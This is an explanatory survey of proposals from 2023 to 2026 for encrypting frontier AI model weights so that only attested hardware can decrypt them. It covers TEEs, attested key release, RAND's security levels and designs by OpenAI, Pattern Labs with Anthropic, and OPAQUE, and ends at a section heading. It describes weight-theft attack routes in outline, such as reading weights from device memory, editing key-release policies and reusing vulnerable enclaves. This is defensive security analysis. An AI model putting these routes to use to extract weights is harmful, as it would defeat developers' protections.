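# Proposals to bind AI model weights to attested hardware, 2023 to 2026

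## What it means to bind model weights to hardware

Hardware binding is any arrangement that makes an AI model's weights work only on particular, identified hardware. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (the order and layout of its mathematical operations) and suitable chips can run the model. Since 2023, security researchers, AI developers, specialists in chip governance and writers on international agreements have proposed encrypting the weights of the most capable models so that only a chip that proves its identity and its state can decrypt them. Some want to prevent theft, and others want an outside body to control where a model runs. The proposals mostly use the same technology, much of which comes from commercial cloud computing, where customers wanted to keep their data from the company that rents out the servers.

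### Why encrypted disks and networks are not enough

Developers keep weights as files, and a copied file works as well as the original. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. Producing these weights takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing. As Jain, Go and Mahajan point out in *CloakLM* (2026), a competitor who steals them can reuse, fine-tune or sell access to the model at almost no extra cost. The owner cannot take the copy back, though the thief still needs accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs.

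Developers already use encryption to protect model weights. It turns plaintext, the readable data, into ciphertext, which is useless without the key. Standard products encrypt data at rest on a disk and in transit over a network. But the weights normally have to be decrypted when the model runs, because a processor needs their actual values to multiply them. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI models at the scale and speed that developers need.

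Model weights are unencrypted while the model is running. Serving software copies them into the accelerator's memory when a service starts, and the chip reads them on every pass through the network. An encrypted disk therefore protects the weights from someone who steals the disk, but does little against someone who controls the machine while the model is running.

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) showed that copying weights from a small device's memory can take little effort. The device was an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a board on which the main processor and the AI accelerator share one memory. Naskar used administrator rights, without exploiting any software flaw, to find where the weights of three small models were in memory, map those addresses into another program and recover every byte. Data-centre GPUs have their own memory, so this exact attack does not carry over to them, but they have other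 weak points. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which an observer on the PCIe bus, which links the processor and GPU, rebuilt a neural network without loss from the traffic alone.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that promotes confidential computing, defines it in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. Both parts of that definition matter for model weights.

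A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the machine's other software and from its operator. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how a server processor does this with an encryption engine, which decrypts data as it arrives from memory and encrypts it again on the way out. No software, including the operating system, can read the keys. Recent TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others.

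NVIDIA extended the arrangement to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. The GPU needs a TEE on the main processor, and the two encrypt the data they exchange over the untrusted bus. A firewall in the GPU also blocks the host machine from the protected region of GPU memory and from most control registers. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested the firewall on an H100 by reading the whole control register space from outside. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. About a thousand registers still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what those registers do. When several Blackwell GPUs share a model, the traffic between them is also encrypted, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on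 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Isolation alone gives a remote party no evidence that a computer is secure, since any computer can claim to be. Attestation provides that evidence through a signed statement, rooted in a secret inside the chip, that identifies the device and the software it is running. ANSSI warns that proof of a genuine TEE means little without proof of the code, because a compromised program inside a genuine TEE can leak whatever it receives.

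Another standard component is the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that uses cryptographic keys internally and does not export them. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes an HSM service that lets customers check that their keys were created inside the certified hardware and never left it. An HSM handles small operations, such as decrypting another key. It does not run a large model, so the key that decrypts the weights must be sent to the machine that runs the model.

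### Attested key release, step by step

Attested key release delivers that key only to the right machine. The idea predates the current worry about frontier models. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document of the internet standards body IETF, already lists it as a use case: a manufacturer ships devices with an encrypted model and releases the key only to those that pass attestation. The key holder decides whether to release the key. The sequence below combines the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the H100's attestation as Gu and colleagues reconstructed it.

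1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key. Often a second key, which stays in a key management service, encrypts the first one. The encrypted weights can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.

2. A machine asks for the key, and the key holder replies with a challenge: an unpredictable number, called a nonce, that the machine must include in its signed statement. A matching nonce proves that the machine signed after the challenge went out, so a recording of some earlier attestation fails.

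3. The TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and puts the public one into its attestation along with the nonce and its measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the software it has loaded. The GPU produces a report of its own. Each H100 carries an identity key that NVIDIA burned into fuses during manufacture. The chip mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, and signs the report with that.

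4. A verifier, which may be the key holder or a service it trusts, checks all this. For the H100 it follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own stored copy of the root in case the machine supplies a false one. It asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. Then it compares the measurements with the reference values for approved firmware and drivers, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements. The key holder needs a similar list for its own software. Any mismatch ends the process.

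5. The key holder encrypts the weight key with the public key from the attestation and sends it back. This seals the key to that one TEE, because nobody else has the private key. The cloud operator can relay the message but cannot open it.

6. The TEE recovers the weight key, fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside its boundary. It then passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

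The certificates in step 4 show that a manufacturer made the chip and vouches for it, but not who owns the chip or where it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks the health of every laptop on its network but does not want to admit every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, a key holder who accepts "any genuine H100 with current firmware" would accept one owned by anyone, anywhere, provided it ran the approved software. How tightly a scheme binds weights to hardware therefore depends on what the key holder requires beyond proof that the chip is genuine.

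### Three forms of binding

The loosest form releases the key to any device that meets a policy. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* documents a commercial version. A customer marks a key as exportable when creating it and attaches a policy, and the service releases the key to any attested TEE that satisfies the policy. This suits cloud computing, where operators move workloads between physical servers, and ANSSI expects it to be the more common choice there. The key holder can restrict release to particular chips by listing their public keys. Each release is decided separately, so the key holder can refuse later requests, but refusing does not affect a machine that already has the weights loaded.

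A stricter form wraps the key for one device's built-in identity. Tessera, Naskar's design for phones and other small devices, is a clear example, with keys in three layers. At the bottom is a pair of RSA keys unique to the device: the manufacturer publishes one in a certificate and fuses the other into the chip, where only a secure enclave can use it. Above that is a random 256-bit key for each model, with which the developer encrypts the weights. The developer delivers this key in a sealed package that Naskar writes as

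B = RSAES-OAEP(pk_dev, k_msk ‖ H_app)

Here pk_dev is the device's public key, k_msk is the model key, and H_app is a hash identifying the one application allowed to use the model key. The symbol ‖ means that the model key and the hash are joined end to end before encryption. In the top layer, the enclave opens the package, checks the application against the hash, and loads the model key into a decryption engine between the shared memory and the accelerator. The engine decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time directly into on-chip memory, so the shared memory holds only ciphertext.

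Someone who copies both the encrypted weights and the package to a second device cannot decrypt the weights, because the second chip has a different private key. Tessera also needs no server to load the weights, which is useful for a device that is often offline. But once the package is on the device, the developer can no longer refuse to let the weights load, as a key holder who answers each request could. Tessera is a reference design that nobody has yet fabricated. Naskar's figure of 98.4% of peak memory bandwidth comes from a model of the hardware that uses timings measured on existing chips, and is an idealised upper bound.

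The remaining form builds the dependence on hardware into the model itself. A hardware-locked network needs a secret held by the device to compute correctly, so a copy gives wrong answers on any other machine. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such scheme, HPNN, and later work in which other researchers recovered information about the key without reading it from the chip. They used the locked model's structure and weights and a series of queries. Ordinary encryption is designed to avoid this weakness, since good ciphertext reveals nothing useful about its key.

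A designer can go further and build the model into the circuit. The closest technology in common use is the field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture to implement a network directly in hardware. Many of these chips accept an encrypted configuration, but the encryption does not protect weights that the chip loads separately from outside memory, and researchers have broken it on two older chip families. Fixing the weights in silicon would remove the loading step, though the developer would still have the original file used to make the chip.

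### A terabyte and 32 bytes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, about 31 billion times smaller.

Without binding, the developer has to guard the full terabyte of weights wherever a copy exists, and a large service keeps copies in many data centres, often in buildings that someone else owns. Binding makes the stored copies matter much less and leaves the developer with fewer things to guard: the key, the process that releases it, and the machines that hold the decrypted weights while running the model. A hardware security module (HSM) can also protect a key far better than anyone can protect a fleet of storage servers.

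The key's small size also makes it easier to smuggle out than the weights. Moving a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours, long enough for a monitor to detect the transfer or for a cap on outgoing traffic to slow or block it. The 32-byte key fits in a single network packet, or on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters. A thief who copied the encrypted weights a year earlier would need only the key to decrypt them.

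Binding also doesn't protect plaintext copies of the weights. Developers usually train and finish a model outside any TEE, so a plaintext version exists before encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying that version once the encrypted one is ready or training the model inside a TEE too. A thief could run a forgotten plaintext backup on unapproved hardware.

During computation on the H100, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, protected by access controls. Published accounts conflict on Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 encrypts its memory, though no cloud provider offered that chip in confidential mode at the time. Jain and colleagues, writing in June 2026, say that both generations keep memory in plaintext behind access controls because encryption would slow every read too much. The difference matters if an attacker can physically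 probe the hardware in a laboratory. But the circuits that do the arithmetic need plaintext in either case, so memory encryption would reduce the exposure but not eliminate it. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package to tap its memory or internal wiring, which are difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip.

The approved software must hold the weights in plaintext, and attestation shows only that it is the program the key holder approved. If that program has an ordinary flaw that lets data out, the weights can leak even though every check passes.

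It helps, then, to keep apart three things an attacker might achieve, a distinction that Oesch and colleagues draw for locked models and that works equally well for encrypted ones:

- The attacker copies the ciphertext. Binding makes this nearly harmless for as long as the key stays secret.
- The attacker recovers usable weights, by stealing the key, tricking the key holder into releasing it, or reading plaintext out of a working machine. Binding makes this harder, and how much harder depends on the hardware, the software and the attacker's resources.
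- The attacker only queries the running model. Binding has no effect here. A user with access, legitimate or stolen, can put the model to harmful use or collect its answers to train an imitation, and the weights never leave the chip.

A claim that a scheme "prevents weight theft" is usually about copies of the encrypted weights. Nearly all of the hard engineering is in keeping an attacker from obtaining usable weights.

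Several groups of proposals build on these parts. The American research organisation RAND and developers including Anthropic, which worked with Pattern Labs, have worked out how to protect encrypted weights on commercial chips. Others propose secure weight modules, purpose-built devices that would store the weights and run the model internally, never releasing the weights. Chip governance researchers want accelerators that enforce rules about what they compute, and some writers on international agreements want an oversight body to control the decryption key. The proposals differ on which attacker to plan for, who should hold the key, and how many of the world's AI chips would have to be included.

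## Encrypted weights on commercial chips: RAND's first reports and the developers' designs

A developer can start binding weights to hardware with chips that are already on sale. Supporters want AI companies to run their models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) on commercial accelerators and keep the weights encrypted everywhere else. Purpose-built hardware could follow. RAND gathered much of the expert opinion behind this approach and defined a scale for ranking attackers and defences. OpenAI described what accelerators would need to do, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed a service around them. In 2026 the company OPAQUE published a specification for releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

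### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND published an interim paper in 2023 that identified about 40 attack vectors, or routes to a developer's weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The final report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), lists 38, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, wiretaps, bribery and a military takeover of the site. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

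Interviews were a primary source for the final report, which gives the number of experts interviewed as 32 in its methods chapter and 31 in its conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

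With their help, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, describing the protection a developer needs to stop it.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
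| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, who have less money but better access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
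| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND is more cautious about the top level, SL5, than about the others. It says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a compliance standard.

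The experts also scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success against an average technology company with basic security, and a 5 means more than 80%. Finding an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data scores 2 for OC1 and OC2, 3 for OC3, and 5 for OC4 and OC5. Bribing an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they disagreed most about the strongest attackers. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion.

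RAND researchers were still using the scale in 2026, when *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal some of it. Weights are easier to enclose because they form a single, very large digital object.

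### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

RAND's benchmarks first include encryption at SL1, which calls for a best effort to encrypt weights in storage and on untrusted networks. SL2 adds stronger encryption and a key management system. SL3 restricts the weights to a few centrally managed locations and lets staff work with them only through interfaces that make copying difficult. None of these measures keeps the weights encrypted on the machine that runs the model.

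RAND addresses that gap at SL4, under the heading "Security During Transport and Use". It asks for one measure, confidential computing "when available", and sets three conditions:

- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks. RAND notes that the GPU versions of the time did not.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only signed code that the developer has specified in advance and audited. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the model's response. It cannot output the weights, the key or anything else that does not come directly from the model.

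A developer that bought GPUs with confidential computing in 2024 could not meet the whole SL4 requirement, because software could not add the missing physical protection. The condition on the key is also stricter than ordinary attested key release, in which an outside service holds the key and sends it to the TEE.

Under "Weight Storage", SL4 requires the developer to keep the weights in a protected setup, anything from one server to a whole data centre, that is physically separate from the outside world. Machines that hold the weights cannot share a room with untrusted devices or be visible through a window. This guards against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which pick up a computer's stray emissions. The developer must also remove cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and any other means of communication the machines do not need. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot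 meet these requirements, and it rules out any cloud arrangement that does not give the developer's hardware at least a separate room.

The remaining SL4 storage measure is a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave, for example using low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5% of the size of the weights, but says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token (the word fragments that language models produce), that is about 400 tokens per second. One server might stay within this limit, but a data centre with thousands of simultaneous users could not. The developer could treat each server as a separate protected setup with its own limit, but an attacker who controlled many servers could then take a different part of the weights from each.

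At SL5, "Weight Storage" gives the developer two options. One is a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave per month. Each device that carries data out must have a capacity of less than 1% of the size of the weights. RAND expects training to take place on such a network, along with at least the research that needs direct access to the weights.

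The other option is a variant of the hardware security module (HSM) built for machine learning. An ordinary HSM guards keys, but this device would hold the weights. It would only allow fine-tuning and running the model, and limits built into the hardware would prevent anyone from extracting the weights through a long series of requests. RAND wants the device's tamperproof enclosure to meet "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels, so the intended specification is unclear. If the developer cannot train the model inside such devices, it would load the weights into them on the isolated network, and no other storage device could leave that network.

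SL5 also calls for formal verification of the most important hardware components. If the weights are not on an isolated network, the hardware that handles outside connections must also add noise and time delays, among other measures, to hinder side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

RAND expected every production deployment at SL5 to use the HSM-like devices, but knew of no existing implementation. It listed their development among the efforts to begin soon because the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years. Other researchers have since developed the idea under the name secure weight module, and work on a fuller SL5 standard is also under way.

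### The case for starting with commercial chips

RAND's interviewees disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 should contain. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible.

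RAND reported "overwhelming agreement" on only two points, confidential computing and the importance of modern, well-built security infrastructure. It said that a correct implementation of confidential computing would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also listed confidential computing among eight urgent priorities for frontier developers. It judged most of the eight feasible within about a year, but warned that confidential computing was harder than the rest.

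The argument for encrypted weights begins with the fact that weights have to be online to be useful. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts them with secrets that can stay offline. A certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, can keep its most important key permanently off the internet, and a cryptocurrency owner can do the same with a "cold wallet". A developer that kept its weights offline would have no product, because users have to reach the machines that run the model. Researchers also need the weights to develop new models.

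The developer can then reduce the risk only by restricting access to the machines that hold readable weights or by keeping readable weights in fewer places. Restricting access slows down the people who do the work, which is why the experts argued about it. With confidential computing, an administrator can maintain a server without being able to read the model on it. This helps less with research because, as RAND notes, popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) gives users full access to the weights.

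An attacker who finds a previously unknown flaw in an ordinary server's operating system can read the weights from memory. On a server with a working TEE, the same attacker gets ciphertext and needs a second flaw, in the TEE, the GPU's firmware, the approved program or the key service. A spare copy of the encrypted weights in a forgotten storage account, which RAND scored as one of the easiest things for a capable attacker to find, would be useless without the key.

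RAND's benchmarks also call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the others. Most conventional defences depend on the operating system and on honest administrators. A TEE can hold when both have failed, so it adds protection that another firewall or access rule would not.

Developers can also buy commercial chips now, while the HSM-like device would need years of work. Customers may pay for much of the development, because the same technology keeps their data private. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that services built to keep prompts private can also protect encrypted weights. It estimates a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

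The experts' agreement is evidence that informed people, many of them employed by the companies that would have to do the work, expected a large benefit, but not that a deployed system has stopped a theft. OpenAI was also cautious. Confidential computing on ordinary processors has had vulnerabilities, and OpenAI saw no reason to expect GPUs to be flawless. The GPUs on sale in 2024 also lacked the protection against physical attacks that RAND asks for at SL4. Still, the case for commercial chips requires only that they improve on servers that hold readable weights in memory, which is hard to dispute if the developer sets the chips up correctly.

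### Three properties OpenAI wants from GPUs

OpenAI's post, published on 3 May 2024, proposes six security measures for AI infrastructure. The first is "Trusted computing for AI accelerators", under which OpenAI lists three properties that GPUs could have. The other five concern isolated networks, data-centre security, audits, AI for cyber defence, and continued research with redundant controls.

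**Attested GPUs.** A GPU could prove cryptographically that it is authentic and nobody has tampered with it. Without such proof, an attacker could connect a program that imitates a GPU and records whatever the server sends, including the weights.

Model weights would stay encrypted in storage and on the host machine, and become readable only when they are loaded on the GPU. OpenAI presents this as an extra layer of defence in case an attacker compromises the host or the storage. The H100 comes close but falls short, because the TEE on the main processor normally decrypts the weights before they reach the GPU, and a flaw in that TEE could expose them.

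If each GPU has its own cryptographic identity, a developer can encrypt weights for one GPU or a chosen group. OpenAI writes that, if this were fully realised, only GPUs "belonging to authorized parties" could decrypt the weights. Users could also encrypt their prompts for the GPUs that will process them.

This last property would let the developer decide which hardware can run the model at all, which goes beyond protecting a server from intruders. A thief with many genuine, up-to-date GPUs could not use the stolen files, because none of those GPUs would be in the chosen group. But a manufacturer's certificate does not show who owns a chip, so someone has to keep a list of which chips belong to which parties, update it when chips change hands, and decide who counts as authorised. OpenAI does not say who that should be. The mechanism protects a company's property if the company keeps the list,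 but a government or an international body could use the same mechanism to control where models run.

OpenAI called the technology "nascent" and its success "far from given". It wanted investment in hardware and software so that the technology could reach the scale and speed that large models need. *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, a later document about the company's partnerships with governments, links to the 2024 post and lists "hardware-backed security" among OpenAI's protections, but gives no technical details.

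### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

OpenAI described what the chips should do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic worked out how to build a service with them, assuming that three parties do not trust one another: the model owner, who has the weights; the data owner, who sends prompts and receives answers; and the service provider, who owns the machines. One company may fill more than one of these roles. They also assume that an attacker may control everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

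The design has a data aspect and a model aspect, and a service can implement either alone. The data aspect keeps prompts and answers confidential. A user's software checks the TEE's attestation, then encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. The user may also want to audit the program to be sure it does not log the conversation.

The model aspect keeps the weights and architecture confidential. It lets a developer run its model on a cloud company's servers, at a smaller site near its users, or on a customer's premises, without giving the owner of the machines a usable copy. Developers already rely on other companies' machines. In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner, Microsoft. In that arrangement, the developer has to trust its partner's staff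 and systems as well as its own. With the model aspect, it would mainly have to trust the hardware and the program inside the TEE.

A company that advertises "confidential AI" may protect only prompts, which can leave the weights exposed, or only the weights, which can let the provider read every conversation.

#### Bringing the accelerator inside the boundary

Most TEEs began on main processors, but the accelerator performs most of the computation in running a large model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring the accelerator inside the protected boundary.

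The accelerator can support confidential computing natively, with its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In the stronger version, only the accelerator can obtain the key, so the rest of the server passes along data it cannot read and needs no TEE. In the other version, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator's TEE over an encrypted channel. The H100 normally works this way, so the developer has to trust two TEEs, often from two manufacturers.

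If the accelerator has no such support, the developer can attach it to the processor's TEE, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging. The processor or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can ensure that only the TEE communicates with the accelerator. The developer can instead treat a whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE. This is simpler to set up, but it puts an entire operating system and any flaws it has inside the TEE.

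Bridging would let a developer use many more kinds of chip, including older ones, but it would protect the weights less well because they travel from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the approach "is not airtight" and may be open to some side-channel attacks. The developer would still need other protections on the accelerator, such as isolated memory and disabled debugging tools.

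The design treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover the links between accelerators. This is a large omission for frontier models, which usually need many chips. A developer would have to protect those links separately, as NVIDIA does with the encrypted connections between its Blackwell GPUs.

#### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key management service, which releases the key to the TEE.

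The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already be able to verify the provider's TEEs. But anyone who can change the rules for releasing the key can release it to themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits the access policy and decrypts the weights, all without breaking the TEE or the encryption. The cloud provider could do something similar, so this arrangement does not protect a model owner who distrusts the provider.

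The model owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company or in its own building. An intruder in the cloud account then can't change the policy. But the model owner has to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network, and write software that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in the attestation check could let a malicious program pass as the approved one.

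The third place is inside the TEE that runs the model. The TEE generates the key, and the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's wording for SL4 and SL5 effectively requires this arrangement. Their reading deserves some weight because Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs co-authored both the interim and final RAND reports.

Some TEEs have no permanent private storage and cannot regenerate the same secret after a restart. If the key exists only in such a TEE's memory, a power cut destroys it and makes the encrypted weights unreadable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping a TEE running at all times, but acknowledge that this complicates the engineering. RAND accepts the risk of permanent loss at SL5, where it says there should be no way to recover a lost key.

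The weights also have to get into the TEE. Training the model inside a TEE would avoid a readable copy outside it. This arrangement is the closest to RAND's text but also the least developed, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover how to do it.

Their other suggestions would work with any of the three locations. The model owner can log every use of the key and look for unexpected requests. For especially risky models, it can keep the key service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to load the weights. This would suit a service that runs the same few machines for weeks better than a large commercial service, which may start new machines at any hour as demand changes.

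#### The program that handles the weights

The program inside the TEE must be able to decrypt the weights, so it is an attractive target. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, this program is a general-purpose loader that receives the weights and architecture, runs the model and returns the answers. It contains no secrets of its own, because anyone with a copy could find them by reverse-engineering it. It can serve many models and may rarely need to change, which makes a careful audit more worthwhile.

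Auditing the source code is not enough, because the program that runs may differ from the code the auditors read. An attacker who controls the machine that builds the program could add a few lines that leak the weights, and attestation would then only confirm that the altered program is the one running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three fixes without preferring one. The parties can each compile the program separately and check that the results are identical (a reproducible build), use software to compare the finished program with its source code, or adopt an open-source version that others have already checked.

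If a developer replaces a loader that has a serious flaw but forgets to remove the old version from the key service's list of approved programs, an attacker can still start the old loader on genuine hardware, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The attack doesn't break the cryptography, so the defence depends on someone keeping the list up to date.

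Encryption methods have limits on how much data one key can safely protect, and a large model may reach them sooner than most data would. AES-GCM, a widely used method, can encrypt at most 2^39 − 256 bits, or about 69 gigabytes, in one operation. A one-terabyte model therefore needs at least 15 operations, each with a starting value that must never repeat under the same key. This is routine for a competent engineer, but the risk of a mistake grows as the developer encrypts more models or copies with one key.

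Encrypted weights are worth stealing even if the implementation is perfect, because an attacker can keep them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore count the theft of encrypted weights as a security risk and advise against using one key for too many copies.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Each company that follows such a design could write its own rules and software for releasing keys. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing for AI, wants a common format. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company released the Weight Custody Manifest as a developer preview in September 2026. The release consists of a specification, a Python software kit and a public set of tests.

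OPAQUE has in mind developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure the customers control, including "sovereign clouds" that keep data within one country. A contract can forbid such a customer to copy the weights, but the developer cannot enforce it technically once the files leave its servers. Much of confidential computing protects customers' data from the companies that process it, but here the developer wants to protect its weights from the customer, who owns the machines and can inspect them for as long as it likes.

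The developer first signs the conditions that the receiving machine must meet. A key broker then enforces them through attested key release. The processor supplies an attestation, and the GPU supplies one "where required". If anything does not meet the conditions, the broker sends no key.

The specification adds a shared way to state the conditions and test whether software follows them, so a developer and a customer need not invent their own. The exchange itself contains little new cryptography. Because the specification says "where required", a developer could ask only for the processor's attestation, but it would then have no direct proof of which GPU receives the weights.

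The developer can also withdraw access if conditions change, by having the broker refuse the next request for the key. To stop a machine that has already loaded the weights, the approved program would have to check in with the broker regularly and erase the weights if the broker no longer accepts it. A developer relying on revocation would therefore need to know how long a machine can run between checks.

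OPAQUE says that it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Such reproducible builds let outsiders check that the kit they download matches its published source, but the result does not cover the program a developer uses to run its model.

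The public tests show less than the runs on hardware. The suite has 91 checks at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10, from first to fourth). All of them use synthetic evidence with made-up root certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder instead of a real key. Pogorelec explains that a pass confirms that the code follows the protocol's logic. A developer has to test the hardware separately, on the machine it plans to use.

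The broker cannot detect that an attacker has already extracted a chip's signing key, because the attacker's signature would be as valid as the chip's own. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this and refers users to published research on physical attacks. The weakness matters more for the Manifest than for a service in the developer's own data centre, because the customer may have the chips in its own building.

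## Purpose-built hardware against state attackers

Commercial chips with a protected mode make weights harder to steal, but some security researchers doubt that they can stop the most capable states. Such states can plant insiders, tamper with servers before delivery, take chips apart in a laboratory and spend years looking for a single flaw. These researchers want developers to run their most sensitive models on devices or in buildings designed solely for that purpose. RAND made an early version of this argument in 2024, when it called for HSM-like devices to hold weights. By August 2026 researchers had outlined such a device, drafted requirements for accelerators and the sites around them, and published a strategy for a whole data centre.

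### Why a protected mode may not be enough

Supporters of purpose-built hardware would rather remove components than harden them, because more components give an attacker more chances to find a flaw. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that even the most advanced deployment of trusted execution environments (TEEs) depends on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Suppose a service relies on 30 components and a state has a 2% chance each year of breaking any given one. If the flaws are independent, the state's chance of breaking at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. With five components, it is about 10%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

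An attacker who gets through can also locate the weights easily. Jain and colleagues note that common serving software, such as PyTorch and vLLM, keeps weights in long unbroken stretches of accelerator memory and reads them in a predictable order. Disguising the weights and sending them to an unprotected accelerator is risky too. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents an attack that breaks ArrowCloak, a scheme of this kind that relies on a TEE in the main processor.

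In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) planned an AI data centre that could withstand attacks by a state. They started from the losses its owner must avoid, rather than from known attacks, and removed every step and feature that the work did not need. They concluded that the "general purpose + controls" approach has "limited upside". This conclusion is a judgement from a planning exercise, not a measurement of how well either kind of system resists attack.

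A new device would be only part of the defence. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with separate work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

### The secure weight module

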